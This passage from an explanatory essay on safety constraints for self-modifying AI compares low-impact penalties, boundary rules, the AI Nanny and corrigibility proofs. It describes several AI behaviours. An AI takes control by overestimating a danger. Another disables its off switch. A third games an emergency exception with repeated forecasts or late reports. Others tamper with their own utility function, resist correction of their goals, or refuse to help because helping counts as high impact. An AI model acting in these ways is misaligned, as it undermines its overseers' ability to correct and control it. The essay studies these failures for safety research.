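4. The action will really put this successor in place.

The first and third conditions imply that the successor does at least as well as its own fallback. That fallback does at least as well as the AI's. Installing the successor is therefore at least as good as the AI's fallback, as the verifier requires.

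The third condition runs into the Löbian obstacle, so the successor has to use a weaker proof system or one of the partial remedies. Soares adds that Fallenstein and Soares's tiling proof carries over to causal graphs, under simpler conditions. His example is Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build other robots.

The fourth condition is very strict, since a cosmic ray or a hardware fault could spoil the installation. Soares therefore gives a version that averages over success and failure, but in the pandemic example this version can block a helpful successor. Suppose that installing a successor has a 1% chance of producing one that kills everyone, and that both the current AI and the successor can fall back on waiting, which gives an 80% chance of survival. The proof counts only the successor's fallback, so the AI calculates 0.99 × 80%, or 79.2%. This is below 80%, so the proof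 fails, even though the successor would probably have stopped the pandemic.

The AI could look for a different proof, but it would have to show what the successor will actually do. Giving the successor a better fallback is easier. If the fallback is DEFEND, with a 91% chance of survival, the calculation gives about 90% and the rewrite passes. The new fallback also makes later comparisons stricter, because the successor may not take any action that leaves a risk above 9%.

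### Seizing control is also better than waiting

With WAIT as the default, the rule approves DEFEND (9% risk) and REWRITE, THEN DEFEND (5% risk). The proof requirement and the low risk cap blocked both actions. But the rule also approves SEIZE CONTROL, because its 18% risk is lower than WAIT's 20%.

The rule only determines which options the AI may take. If the AI then picks the permitted option that makes the most vaccine, for example, it may well choose to command every laboratory and power grid. An AI that picked the option with the least total risk would choose REWRITE, THEN DEFEND, but it would have little need for the rule.

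A mistaken estimate makes this much worse. Suppose the AI estimates the risk of waiting at 20% when it is really 2%. SEIZE CONTROL still carries its own 18% risk, so it is nine times as dangerous as waiting, but it passes anyway. The table compares the two cases, assuming that each option removes the same share of the outside risk and adds the same risk of its own in both.

| Option | Total risk if waiting carries 20% | Total risk if waiting carries 2% | Smallest risk of waiting at which the option should pass |
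|---|---|---|---|
| DEFEND | 9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| REWRITE, THEN DEFEND | 5% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| SEIZE CONTROL | 18% | 18% | 18% |

DEFEND is a fairly safe choice because it would be no worse than waiting even if the AI had overestimated the pandemic risk twelvefold. The same is true of the rewrite for overestimates of up to about eight and a half times. SEIZE CONTROL, the most drastic option, is justified only if the estimate is almost exactly right or too low.

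This suggests adding a margin. If the rule required an option to at least halve the risk of waiting, an AI that estimated that risk at 20% could approve DEFEND and the rewrite but not SEIZE CONTROL. However, the margin would again block some actions that reduce risk. If waiting carried a 5% risk, DEFEND would cut it to 3% and the rewrite to 2.75%, and neither would pass. The rule would also still allow an AI to seize control if it overestimated the risk of waiting at 36% or more.

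### Penalising any large change

Another way to rule out SEIZE CONTROL is to compare the whole state of the world, since taking over every laboratory changes far more than the level of risk. *Low-impact* designs do this by penalising an AI for making the world differ from a baseline.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from an AI with a harmless goal, such as making paperclips, that could take over the Earth to make more of them. They propose that the AI maximise

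*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at the task and has an upper limit, *R* measures how much the AI changes the world, and *μ* sets how much the change matters. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never started. To give the AI a real possibility to reason about, they would send its start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing.

One of their measures of *R* uses millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values for these quantities. An AI that set out to take over the world would probably disturb some of the quantities early on. Because *R* compares probabilities, it leaves out chaotic effects that the AI could not predict. For example, if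 an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then decides a tied election, it has affected the result but could not have forecast which way.

The pandemic example shows why the measure needs so many quantities. If *R* measured only the chance that humanity survives, SEIZE CONTROL would count as having the least impact of the three actions, because it changes that chance by just 2 percentage points compared with waiting, while DEFEND changes it by 11 and the rewrite by 15. Adding other quantities would reveal the larger impact of seizing control, but it wouldn't reduce the measured impact of DEFEND, because *R* counts improvements as changes too. Armstrong and Levinstein say that people want a low *negative* impact, but that nobody can list the negative impacts in advance.

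Designers could start with *μ* so high that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein do not think this is especially safe. The AI might do nothing through a million small reductions, then become dangerous at the next one. A setting that is both useful and safe may not exist, since even news that an AI had done something could change economic policy or later research.

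Training experiments have shown that penalties can lead to inaction. *RLVP* (2026) reports that success fell to zero in every run when training used a penalty with no reward for completing the task. It calls this the "inaction trap" and recommends keeping the reward as the main incentive. The paper concerns penalties for breaking rules during a task, not penalties for impact on the world.

### What counts as doing nothing?

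The penalty also depends on the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines: the starting state, lasting inaction and step-by-step inaction. The paper tests each on learning programs in small grid worlds, with several ways of measuring the difference from the baseline.

The *starting state* is the world as it was when the AI began. In one test, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person while the AI walks to a goal. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change. With this baseline and the two finer measures of difference, the AI took the dish off the belt only to prevent this change.

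*Lasting inaction* is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the AI leaves it alone. In another test, a vase was on the belt and would fall off the end and break, and the AI got a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a difference. Under most of the measures, the AI lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

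The *step-by-step inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action. The AI is penalized once for lifting the vase and has no reason to undo the action afterwards. With this baseline, it saved the vase under every measure and also left the sushi alone.

The vase test represents, on a small scale, any disaster that is already under way. The next table applies the same test to a pandemic, for an AI whose reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

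| Baseline | If the AI's task is to stop the pandemic | If the AI has some other task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Stops it, and resists other lasting changes | Has a reason to stop it anyway |
| Lasting inaction | Stops it, then has a reason to let it return | Leaves it alone |
| Step-by-step inaction | Stops it | Leaves it alone |

The starting-state baseline gives every AI a reason to fight the pandemic because it penalizes irreversible changes, even those the AI didn't cause. The same penalty led the AI to take away the sushi. It would also apply to much of ordinary life, and SEIZE CONTROL would be a good way to prevent those changes. The other two baselines avoid this problem because they don't penalize anything that would have happened without the AI, but that includes the pandemic.

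Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe. Bad results of doing nothing do not count against the AI, because it did not cause them. The paper defines interference as departing from the baseline for any purpose other than the current task. Under this definition, an AI tasked with sorting lists would be interfering if it stopped a pandemic.

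Their own design rewards an AI for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out other tasks later. To prevent interference, it gives no credit for keeping a task possible if that task would have become impossible by default. If a pandemic were certain to kill everyone, the AI would get no credit for preserving any future task that involved living people, so it would have no reason to save them unless someone had made that its task.

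Some measures count only lost options, so they would not penalise an AI for saving people. In another of the 2018 tests, however, the AI could disable its own off switch. With lasting inaction as the baseline, most of the measures that counted only losses failed to prevent this, while those that counted every change did prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues note, however, that counting every change makes it harder for an AI to do good.

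### When the AI's own mistakes become the default

Step-by-step inaction can leave an AI with no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion, which matters for any rule that compares acting with waiting. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI that leaves a house to go shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the penalty includes a forecast of delayed effects, the AI is penalized for the vase as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the default already includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Under lasting inaction, the AI compares the result with a world in which it stayed at home and the vase survived, so it closes the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend lasting inaction as the baseline for this reason.

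A self-modifying AI could loosen its own constraint by making a mistake. Suppose it handles a virus carelessly, so that the risk of catastrophe will be 40% if it now does nothing. A no-worse-than-default rule that recalculates the default at each step will then let the AI do anything that keeps the risk at or below 40%.

Keeping the original 20% as the limit does not work either. If destroying the virus would reduce the risk from 40% to 25%, the rule still forbids it because 25% is above the limit. The AI then does nothing, and the risk stays at 40%. The blocking objection therefore also applies here, where the AI has the most reason to act.

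Sometimes inaction is dangerous from the start. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that an AI driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway. Designers could use "follow the road" as the default instead, but they would need a different default for each kind of work.

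Lindner and colleagues argue that designers need a new baseline that lets an AI undo its harmful side effects without also undoing the good it was asked to do. They also point out that an AI that forecasts better foresees more consequences of its actions. A low-impact AI may therefore become more reluctant to act as it becomes more capable, which is a problem for a design meant to stay useful through many rewrites.

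Recent work has not settled the choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses step-by-step inaction, because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalise departures from a cautious baseline action. Their guarantee assumes that this action is harmless, which WAIT would not be in the pandemic. They acknowledge that such an action can be hard to specify and that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

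### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that a low-impact AI might be unable to prevent a disaster. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could deflect it if aimed correctly. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help because saving the planet is a very large change.

One proposal uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser. Alice gives the correct *x*-coordinate and Bob gives the *y*-coordinate. The designers build Alice to consider only what would happen if Bob were switched off. Without a *y*-coordinate, the laser would miss, so Alice's answer would change almost nothing. She can therefore give it without breaking her low-impact rule, even if she is nearly certain that Bob is switched on. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. People then combine the coordinates and fire the laser.

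The penalty still restrains each AI in other ways. If Alice escaped from her computer and took over the world, this would be a huge change whether Bob was on or off, so her rule forbids it. The design would therefore permit the rescue and forbid the takeover. Neither a low cap nor the no-worse-than-default rule can do both in the pandemic.

But people, not Alice and Bob, notice the asteroid, judge that deflecting it is worthwhile, divide the job in two and combine the answers. If they asked for a city's coordinates instead, each number would still be harmless alone, and each AI could supply it. The low-impact rule limits what the AIs do on their own initiative, but the safety of the combined result depends on whoever combines the answers.

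Armstrong and Levinstein list the accidental version as an unsolved problem, since many individually low-impact AIs could together change the world a great deal. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch. The laser relies on a similar indifference, and neither AI has an internal way to distinguish the planned combination from a harmful one.

The method also works only in a narrow setting. If Alice and Bob were robots that could walk around, each would see that the other was switched on but have to act as if it were off, and their behaviour would become unpredictable. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* considers a harder version, in which each AI designs a robot that moves around before aiming the laser.

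*high impact from low impact continued* describes a possible failure in which Alice builds a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. Her rule covers only the first case, so the robot could do anything in the second. Even asking only for a number may be unsafe. In a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post about the paper, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that an AI left to work out the physics itself might find an unintended way to influence the world through the "correct" coordinate. She thought that if people had a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they could simply use a safe program for solving mathematical problems.

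Armstrong and Levinstein offer another method that might suit the pandemic better. People choose a success that could have happened without the AI, and the AI compares only worlds in which that success happens. In their example, the AI gives investment advice, and its owner announces a year later that the advice was good. For a vaccine, the world in which it works with the AI's help would have to resemble the world in which it works without that help. This test could allow ordinary laboratory advice but would rule out seizing every laboratory. However, people must first know which success to ask for, and that success must have had a reasonable chance of happening without the AI.

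### Which default, and whose estimate?

The same choice of default decides what the no-worse-than-default rule allows. In the earlier case, a public-health campaign cuts the pandemic risk to 9% without the AI. With that as the default, the rule still approves DEFEND and the rewrite but forbids SEIZE CONTROL. If the AI instead assumes that nobody would respond without it, the limit returns to 20% and the rule allows SEIZE CONTROL again, even though the options have not changed.

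The AI usually makes that forecast itself, and modifying itself can change how it forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what happens when an AI calculates its own penalty and then modifies the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They give an argument that this shouldn't matter, since an AI committed to low impact would ensure that its later versions were too, but they don't find the argument fully reassuring.

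The comparison rule is also vulnerable to errors in the successor's risk estimates. A successor that estimated the risk of waiting at 40% when it was really 2% could seize control even under the rule that demands halving the risk. One that estimated it at 1% when it was really 20% would calculate that DEFEND raises the risk to 1.4% and the rewrite raises it to 2.15%, so it would wait.

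## Can the constraint have exceptions, or leave the decision to people?

Every comparison of risks depends on the AI's own estimates. Designers who do not trust those estimates could forbid only the worst harms, let the AI act but not improve itself, or make it ask people first.

### Forbidding only threats to survival

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, directed a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. He proposed giving the first powerful AIs a short list of rules against catastrophe and leaving the rest of morality for later. The plan depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, also known as the *deontic feasibility hypothesis*. ("Deontic" means "concerning duties".)

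According to *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a post that Dalrymple endorsed, the hypothesis concerns a set of humanly understandable features of the future, each scored at zero or below. It holds that existential safety is very likely if every score stays near zero, and that technology within the reach of science can probably keep the scores there.

In an explanation of Dalrymple's plan that he proofread, Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Dalrymple hoped similar rules would keep an AI safe for a few weeks, until people had a better solution. Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on such rules for decades could be risky because the AI would have so much influence.

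Most of Dalrymple's rules would protect *boundaries*, such as the one between a person's body and everything outside it. He would define them with Markov blankets, a tool from statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. For someone who knows the state of the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

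In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agrees that the boundaries to protect are mainly those of humans, to some degree those of animals and plants, and maybe those of nations and institutions. Clean air and water would need separate rules. A commenter points out that property and territory depend on law and custom, so no AI could discover their boundaries from physics alone. Even for bodily boundaries, somebody has to decide how much counts as a violation, because breathing near someone puts carbon dioxide into their lungs and serving them a drink puts alcohol into their blood.

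The plan has an admitted drawback, which *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes. The AI probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's boundary. The AI could still be used against violence and pandemics, which cross boundaries from outside. The drawback is large, but it is not a case of the blocking objection, because cancer does not threaten human survival.

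The constraint therefore seems to suit the fictitious pandemic, but a vaccine is usually given with a needle, which crosses the skin. Dalrymple gives the similar example of a surgeon who cuts out a tumour with the patient's consent. An AI that protected boundaries without a concept of consent would stop the operation. Dalrymple would like to add "boundary protocols", which would allow agreed crossings, and he credits the idea to the researcher Andrew Critch. He did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

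Consent does not help with someone who is building the virus on purpose. Dalrymple has described a "night watchman" AI that would guarantee everyone a basic level of security and do nothing else. He thinks it must be able to threaten force credibly, though perhaps only to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Its aim would be to make the score of the worst-off citizen as high as possible, where a violated boundary counts as negative and an intact one as zero. (Lack of basic resources also lowers the score.)

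Dalrymple gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows what this aim would permit. Suppose death scores −10, arrest scores −1, and a saboteur has a 20% chance of releasing a virus that kills everyone.

| What the watchman does | Score of the worst-off citizen | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 | −2 |
| Arrests the saboteur | −1 | −1 |
| Kills the saboteur | −10 | −10 |

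The watchman makes the arrest, which shows that it can cross a boundary to stop a greater danger. But if an arrest is impossible, it does nothing, leaving a 20% chance of extinction, because one death lowers the worst score as much as eight billion deaths would.

Adding up all the violations would correct this. In the discussion under *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, one participant argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical even though it crossed his boundary. A defender of boundaries wondered whether the rule should minimise net violations, then noticed with distaste that this comes close to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. An AI that added up violations would also depend on its own estimates again, so it could justify killing someone by overestimating the danger they posed.

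The same participant described how an AI could kill everyone without crossing any boundary. It could automate the whole economy, wait until people no longer know how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. The defender replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. Without a promise, the rule would permit the AI to stop, and an AI whose default action is to do nothing might stop by accident.

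Dalrymple's plan also required a formal model of much of the world, and proofs that the AI would keep its scores near zero in that model. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency changed course because frontier AI was improving faster than expected. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026, timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely, and that the programme had turned to making society more resilient.

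Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in systems such as power grids and air traffic control. An AI that helps build one reduces an outside risk with the owners' consent, so it can respect boundaries without sacrificing safety. The conflict remains when the danger is inside a laboratory whose owners refuse entry.

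### Letting the AI act but not improve itself

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, considers an AI with far greater powers and a limit on its intelligence. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its job would be to prevent disasters while people worked out how to create a much more intelligent AI safely.

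Goertzel would program it with these goals and limits:

- a strong inhibition against changing its programmed goals
- a strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence rapidly
- a duty to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
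- a strong inhibition against any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
- a duty to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

He calls the proposal odious and says it irritates him. But he believes that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps its goals while improving itself without limit.

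This AI could respond to a pandemic and work on cancer. But the design would also let it control the world's cameras and robots, which amounts to SEIZE CONTROL, an option whose own risk is 18%. The design's ban on rapid self-improvement could rule out REWRITE, THEN DEFEND, which has the lowest total risk of the four options.

Critics have argued that the cap on intelligence does little to make such an AI safe. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", a self-improving AI that reliably benefits people. Vladimir Nesov commented on Althaus's 2011 post *LINK* that the Nanny seems even harder than Friendly AI, because its designers also want it to do a specific job. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's version would still be superintelligent and hard to control,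 and looks for a simpler system that is closer to a human.

The cap protects against a rewrite that corrupts the AI's goals, but not against goals that were wrong from the start. For example, the AI has to predict which actions people would oppose, and their answer may depend on how it describes the action. An AI that already controls the world's robots needs no extra intelligence to do great harm. Goertzel accepts that nobody can specify the goals perfectly. He relies on the AI's duty to listen, but admits that the AI might misinterpret that duty too. He offers no remedy if someone notices a fatal flaw just after the AI starts.

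Because the AI isn't allowed to improve itself quickly, it can stay in charge only by stopping people from building anything better. The cap also postpones the problem of self-modification, since after 200 years somebody must establish that the more intelligent successor is safe. If nobody can, Goertzel suggests running the AI Nanny for a couple of hundred years more. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers an AI that would hold off its more intelligent successors for ever. If that permanently deprived humanity of its prospects, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

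Goertzel replies to most objections that the alternatives may be worse. An outside risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 18% over 200 years, so an AI Nanny that removed all of it but had an 18% risk of its own would roughly break even. At 1% a year, the outside risk reaches 87%, and the AI Nanny looks much better. The choice depends on a 200-year forecast, which nobody can check before deciding.

### An AI that asks first

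An AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria for corrigibility: the AI shuts down when people ask, does not stop them from asking, does not try to get itself shut down, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise carries out its task.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to guarantee these properties with a fixed ranking of goals. The basic model is a one-round game in which neither the AI nor the person has all the relevant information. The AI can act immediately and disable its off switch, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.

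| Rank | Goal | How the AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the off switch | Loses points if it changes the expected chance that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 if any is false |
| 4 | Low impact | Loses points for changing how well the world serves a range of other goals |
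| 5 | The task | Usefulness, within fixed upper and lower limits |

The AI multiplies each score by a weight and maximises the total. Nayebi's conditions make the weights on higher-priority goals large enough that the lower-priority goals can never outweigh them. Suppose the weights are 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any impact loses the full point. On deference, waiting scores 16 points more than acting at once. Acting could score at most 8 points more on truthfulness, 3 more on low impact and 2 more on the task, a total of 13, so the AI always waits.

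Nayebi proves that an AI that maximises this total perfectly will wait whenever it can, keep the switch working, tell the truth and have the least possible impact. It considers the task only after all of these. This order holds for any task. Even if the task is to prevent human extinction, success is still worth only 2 points more than failure.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI can do more harm than good, because the person may approve something harmful. Two assumptions rule out a negative expected result. *Vigilance* means the person switches the AI off whenever the proposed action looks worse than shutdown. *Caution* means shutting down immediately has an expected value of at least zero.

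Both assumptions allow a great deal of blocking. Vigilance requires the person to refuse harmful actions but not to approve helpful ones, so someone who refuses everything is perfectly vigilant, and the AI then never helps with the pandemic. Caution may fail when outside risk is high, because shutting down the AI leaves the pandemic to spread. If designers assign a normal year a value of zero, a 20% chance of extinction could make the value of shutdown negative.

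The AI may not even propose a rescue, because it ranks low impact above the task, like the low-impact AI that would not help to deflect an asteroid. The outcome depends on which impacts the designers measure, which Nayebi leaves open. Even if people approve a rescue in advance, the AI could still rank a smaller action higher.

A real AI would have to learn the five scores and would make mistakes. Nayebi gives an upper limit on the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has a measurable impact in one round. The limit is a constant times (*planning error* + 4 × *scoring error*), and the constant depends on how far the weights exceed the required gaps. The constant is 5/3 for the weights above, so a planning error of 0.01 and a scoring error of 0.005 allow up to a 5% chance of failure per round.

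For self-modification, Nayebi extends the game to many rounds, in which the AI can create other AIs. Each new AI must inherit the same five goals word for word, which fixes a successor's goals in advance. But the theorem's conditions are very demanding. Every safety margin must be greater than 2*Mγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *M* is the sum of the weights (with the last multiplied by the task limit) and *γ* is how much the next round counts compared with this one. The smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, and *M* is always more than 4.5 times that weight, so *γ* must be below 0.1. A vaccine that takes three rounds to develop would then count for less than a thousandth as much as one available now.

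Some short-sightedness is intentional. In a comment on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work, a reader doubted that strictly ranked goals would work in practice, because an AI that is never quite certain it has met its first goal could spend all its effort on that goal and ignore the rest. Nayebi replied that the four safety goals only test the current step, and that the AI can satisfy the first by waiting. The reader agreed that this works mathematically, but thought the hard part would be getting an actual AI to be short-sighted in the right way.

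### Requests that people cannot answer

In Nayebi's game, the person answers within the same round, so the AI never has to wait while the danger grows. Suppose each day of delay adds one percentage point to the risk that remains after DEFEND. The total risk is 9% if people approve DEFEND today and 16% if they take a week. After 11 days the risk reaches 20%, and approving DEFEND is no better than waiting. In a cyberattack, people might have only minutes to decide.

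People can prepare for some emergencies by approving actions in advance, such as disconnecting an infected computer from a network. The AI can then act quickly, without having to judge how serious the emergency is. But advance approval covers only the dangers people foresaw, and an AI more intelligent than they are may be most useful against the ones they missed.

Complex rewrites are hard for people to check even when there is plenty of time. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams once produced in months, while the ability to check it has lagged behind. Suppose that 2 of every 100 rewrites an AI proposes are dangerous and that reviewers cannot tell which. If they approve the same share of dangerous and safe rewrites, 2% of the approved rewrites will still be dangerous, whether that share is 90% or 10%. At 10%, they also block most of the useful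 rewrites. Human approval reduces the risk per approved rewrite only if people reject a larger share of the dangerous rewrites than of the safe ones.

Software could help people decide, but Nayebi proves that no program can determine for every possible AI whether it will ever break the rules of corrigibility. The proof uses an AI that does nothing unless another program finishes running, in which case it misbehaves. A checker that could always judge this AI correctly could also determine whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

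Checking an AI for a limited number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi recommends repeating such checks regularly. Kolly and Segerie describe a related safeguard in Dalrymple's plan, a "shutdown timer" that makes the AI's reward negative after a set time, perhaps a week, so it has a reason to stop before then. Both methods suit short jobs. A successor that runs laboratories for ten years would need hundreds of renewals, and it could do irreversible damage between them.

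An *emergency exception* would avoid slow approval by letting the AI act alone when there is a grave danger and no time to ask, but even an honest AI would often use it by mistake. Suppose there is a real emergency on one day in a thousand, and on any other day the AI has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking there is one. Over a thousand days, it would act on about ten false alarms and one real emergency.

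An AI that wants to act could reach the same conclusion in other ways. It could run fifty forecasts, each with an independent 2% chance of wrongly showing an emergency, which would give it a 64% chance of finding at least one that justifies action, without having to lie about the result. It could also notice a real danger early but report it only when people no longer had time to answer. If it can modify itself, it could install a successor that is quicker to judge that there is an emergency, unless the constraint also protects the part of the AI that makes that judgment.

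Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). An exception to the constraint widens an AI's authorised scope when people are least able to check what it is doing.

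Designers could let a separate panel declare an emergency, so that the AI doesn't decide this itself. This would work only if the panel had evidence that did not come from the AI, and the panel could still be slow or mistaken. Designers could instead permit only actions that people can undo, which would limit the damage from false alarms. But some actions that reduce risk, such as destroying the only stock of a virus, cannot be undone.

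Exceptions and human decisions therefore don't fully answer the blocking objection. With a narrow exception, the constraint still blocks the AI in any emergency its drafters did not foresee, while a broad exception gives great power to whoever decides whether it applies. Without an exception, the rescue depends on people understanding the AI's request and answering it in time.

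## What if the AI weighs all the risks without a constraint?

Designers can avoid arguing over exceptions by forbidding nothing. In *unconstrained weighing*, the AI estimates how well each possible action or rewrite of itself would turn out by its present goals, and chooses the best one.

If the AI in the pandemic example aims to minimise total existential risk and its estimates are correct, it chooses REWRITE, THEN DEFEND, which has a total risk of 5%. The blocking objection does not arise, because no rule forbids the rewrite for carrying some risk of its own. The AI does not choose SEIZE CONTROL, which the no-worse-than-default rule allowed, because two other options are safer.

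The AI would also hold back when acting was not worth the danger. Suppose again that each option removes a fixed share of the outside risk and adds a fixed risk of its own. If the outside risk is below about 1.7%, waiting is best. Between 1.7% and 4%, DEFEND is best, and above 4%, the rewrite is best. SEIZE CONTROL is never best. These cut-offs follow from the risks, so nobody has to choose them.

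But the AI uses its current goals to decide whether to approve the rewrite, and the rewrite could change those goals. Without a constraint to protect them, they last only if the AI has a reason to keep them.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent AI would protect its goals of its own accord, because its later versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

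At each step, their agents choose what to do in the world and which policy or utility function to have at the next step. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, based on what has happened so far. Later scores count for less, with their weight shrinking by a factor *γ* per step. The agent can make any modification at any time, which overstates what a real AI could do.

The three agents value an action differently. Let *h* be the history up to and including the action and its observed result, and let *V* be the value of all later steps.

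| Agent | Value of an action | How it judges the future |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*ₙₑₓₜ(*h*) + *γV*(*h*)] | By whatever utility function it will have then |
| Ignorant | E[*u*ₙₒw(*h*) + *γV*(*h*, present policy)] | By its present utility function, as if its present policy would go on choosing |
| Realistic | E[*u*ₙₒw(*h*) + *γV*(*h*, next policy)] | By its present utility function, knowing that the new policy will choose |

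In a hypothetical case, an AI that values human survival faces a pandemic. If it keeps its goal and fights the pandemic, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving. If it replaces its goal with one that gives every outcome the maximum score, it will then do nothing, and humanity's chance of surviving will be 80%.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
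| Hedonistic | 0.95 | 1 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.95 | 0.95 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.95 | 0.80 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than install a utility function that always returns 1. Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. It gives itself maximum utility forever and no longer needs to win. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to stay switched on, and people may struggle to stop it.

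An ignorant agent has no reason to seek or avoid changes to its goals, because its forecasts leave out how those changes would affect its later choices. It may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. Designers can easily build such an agent by giving it a model of the world in which its actions affect only things outside it.

Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goals. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's present policy is the best one by its original goal, and it considers a new policy that would choose worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, the new policy has a lower expected value, and the agent does not install it. Any policy it does install is therefore also best by the original goal, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can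 still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations, and its designers do not have to penalise self-modification.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do to it. Everitt and colleagues leave agents that have to learn this for later work. They also point out that a realistic agent resists designers who try to correct a mistake in its goals. If the designers want the agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a built-in habit of trying unfamiliar actions, because trying them usually lowers its expected score. Although it won't tamper with its own goal, it might tamper with the chess program that reports who has won.

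### Trusting a later self

A realistic agent already takes the best available action in every situation, so no rewrite can improve its decisions. The AI in the pandemic, however, rewrites itself because it is not yet good enough at biology. It expects its successor to make better choices but cannot predict what they will be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff held that any useful theory of tiling must cover this situation, a requirement they called the Vingean principle.

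Demski and colleagues look for such a theory among AIs that maximise expected utility, where Löb's theorem is no longer the obstacle. They define trust between versions of an AI: one version trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later version. A design tiles if each version trusts all later versions. Trust is relative to a particular set of possible modifications, so an AI might trust its successor's goals and still want to replace the successor's sorting routine.

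Common ways of maximising expected utility fail this test. In one thought experiment, a being that predicts the AI perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the AI for $10. On tails, it pays the AI $100, but only if the AI would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). Once the coin has landed heads, an AI that judges by what it now knows refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the flip, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an AI that pays.

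Demski and colleagues use *updateless decision theory*, which avoids this conflict. An updateless AI takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin landed.

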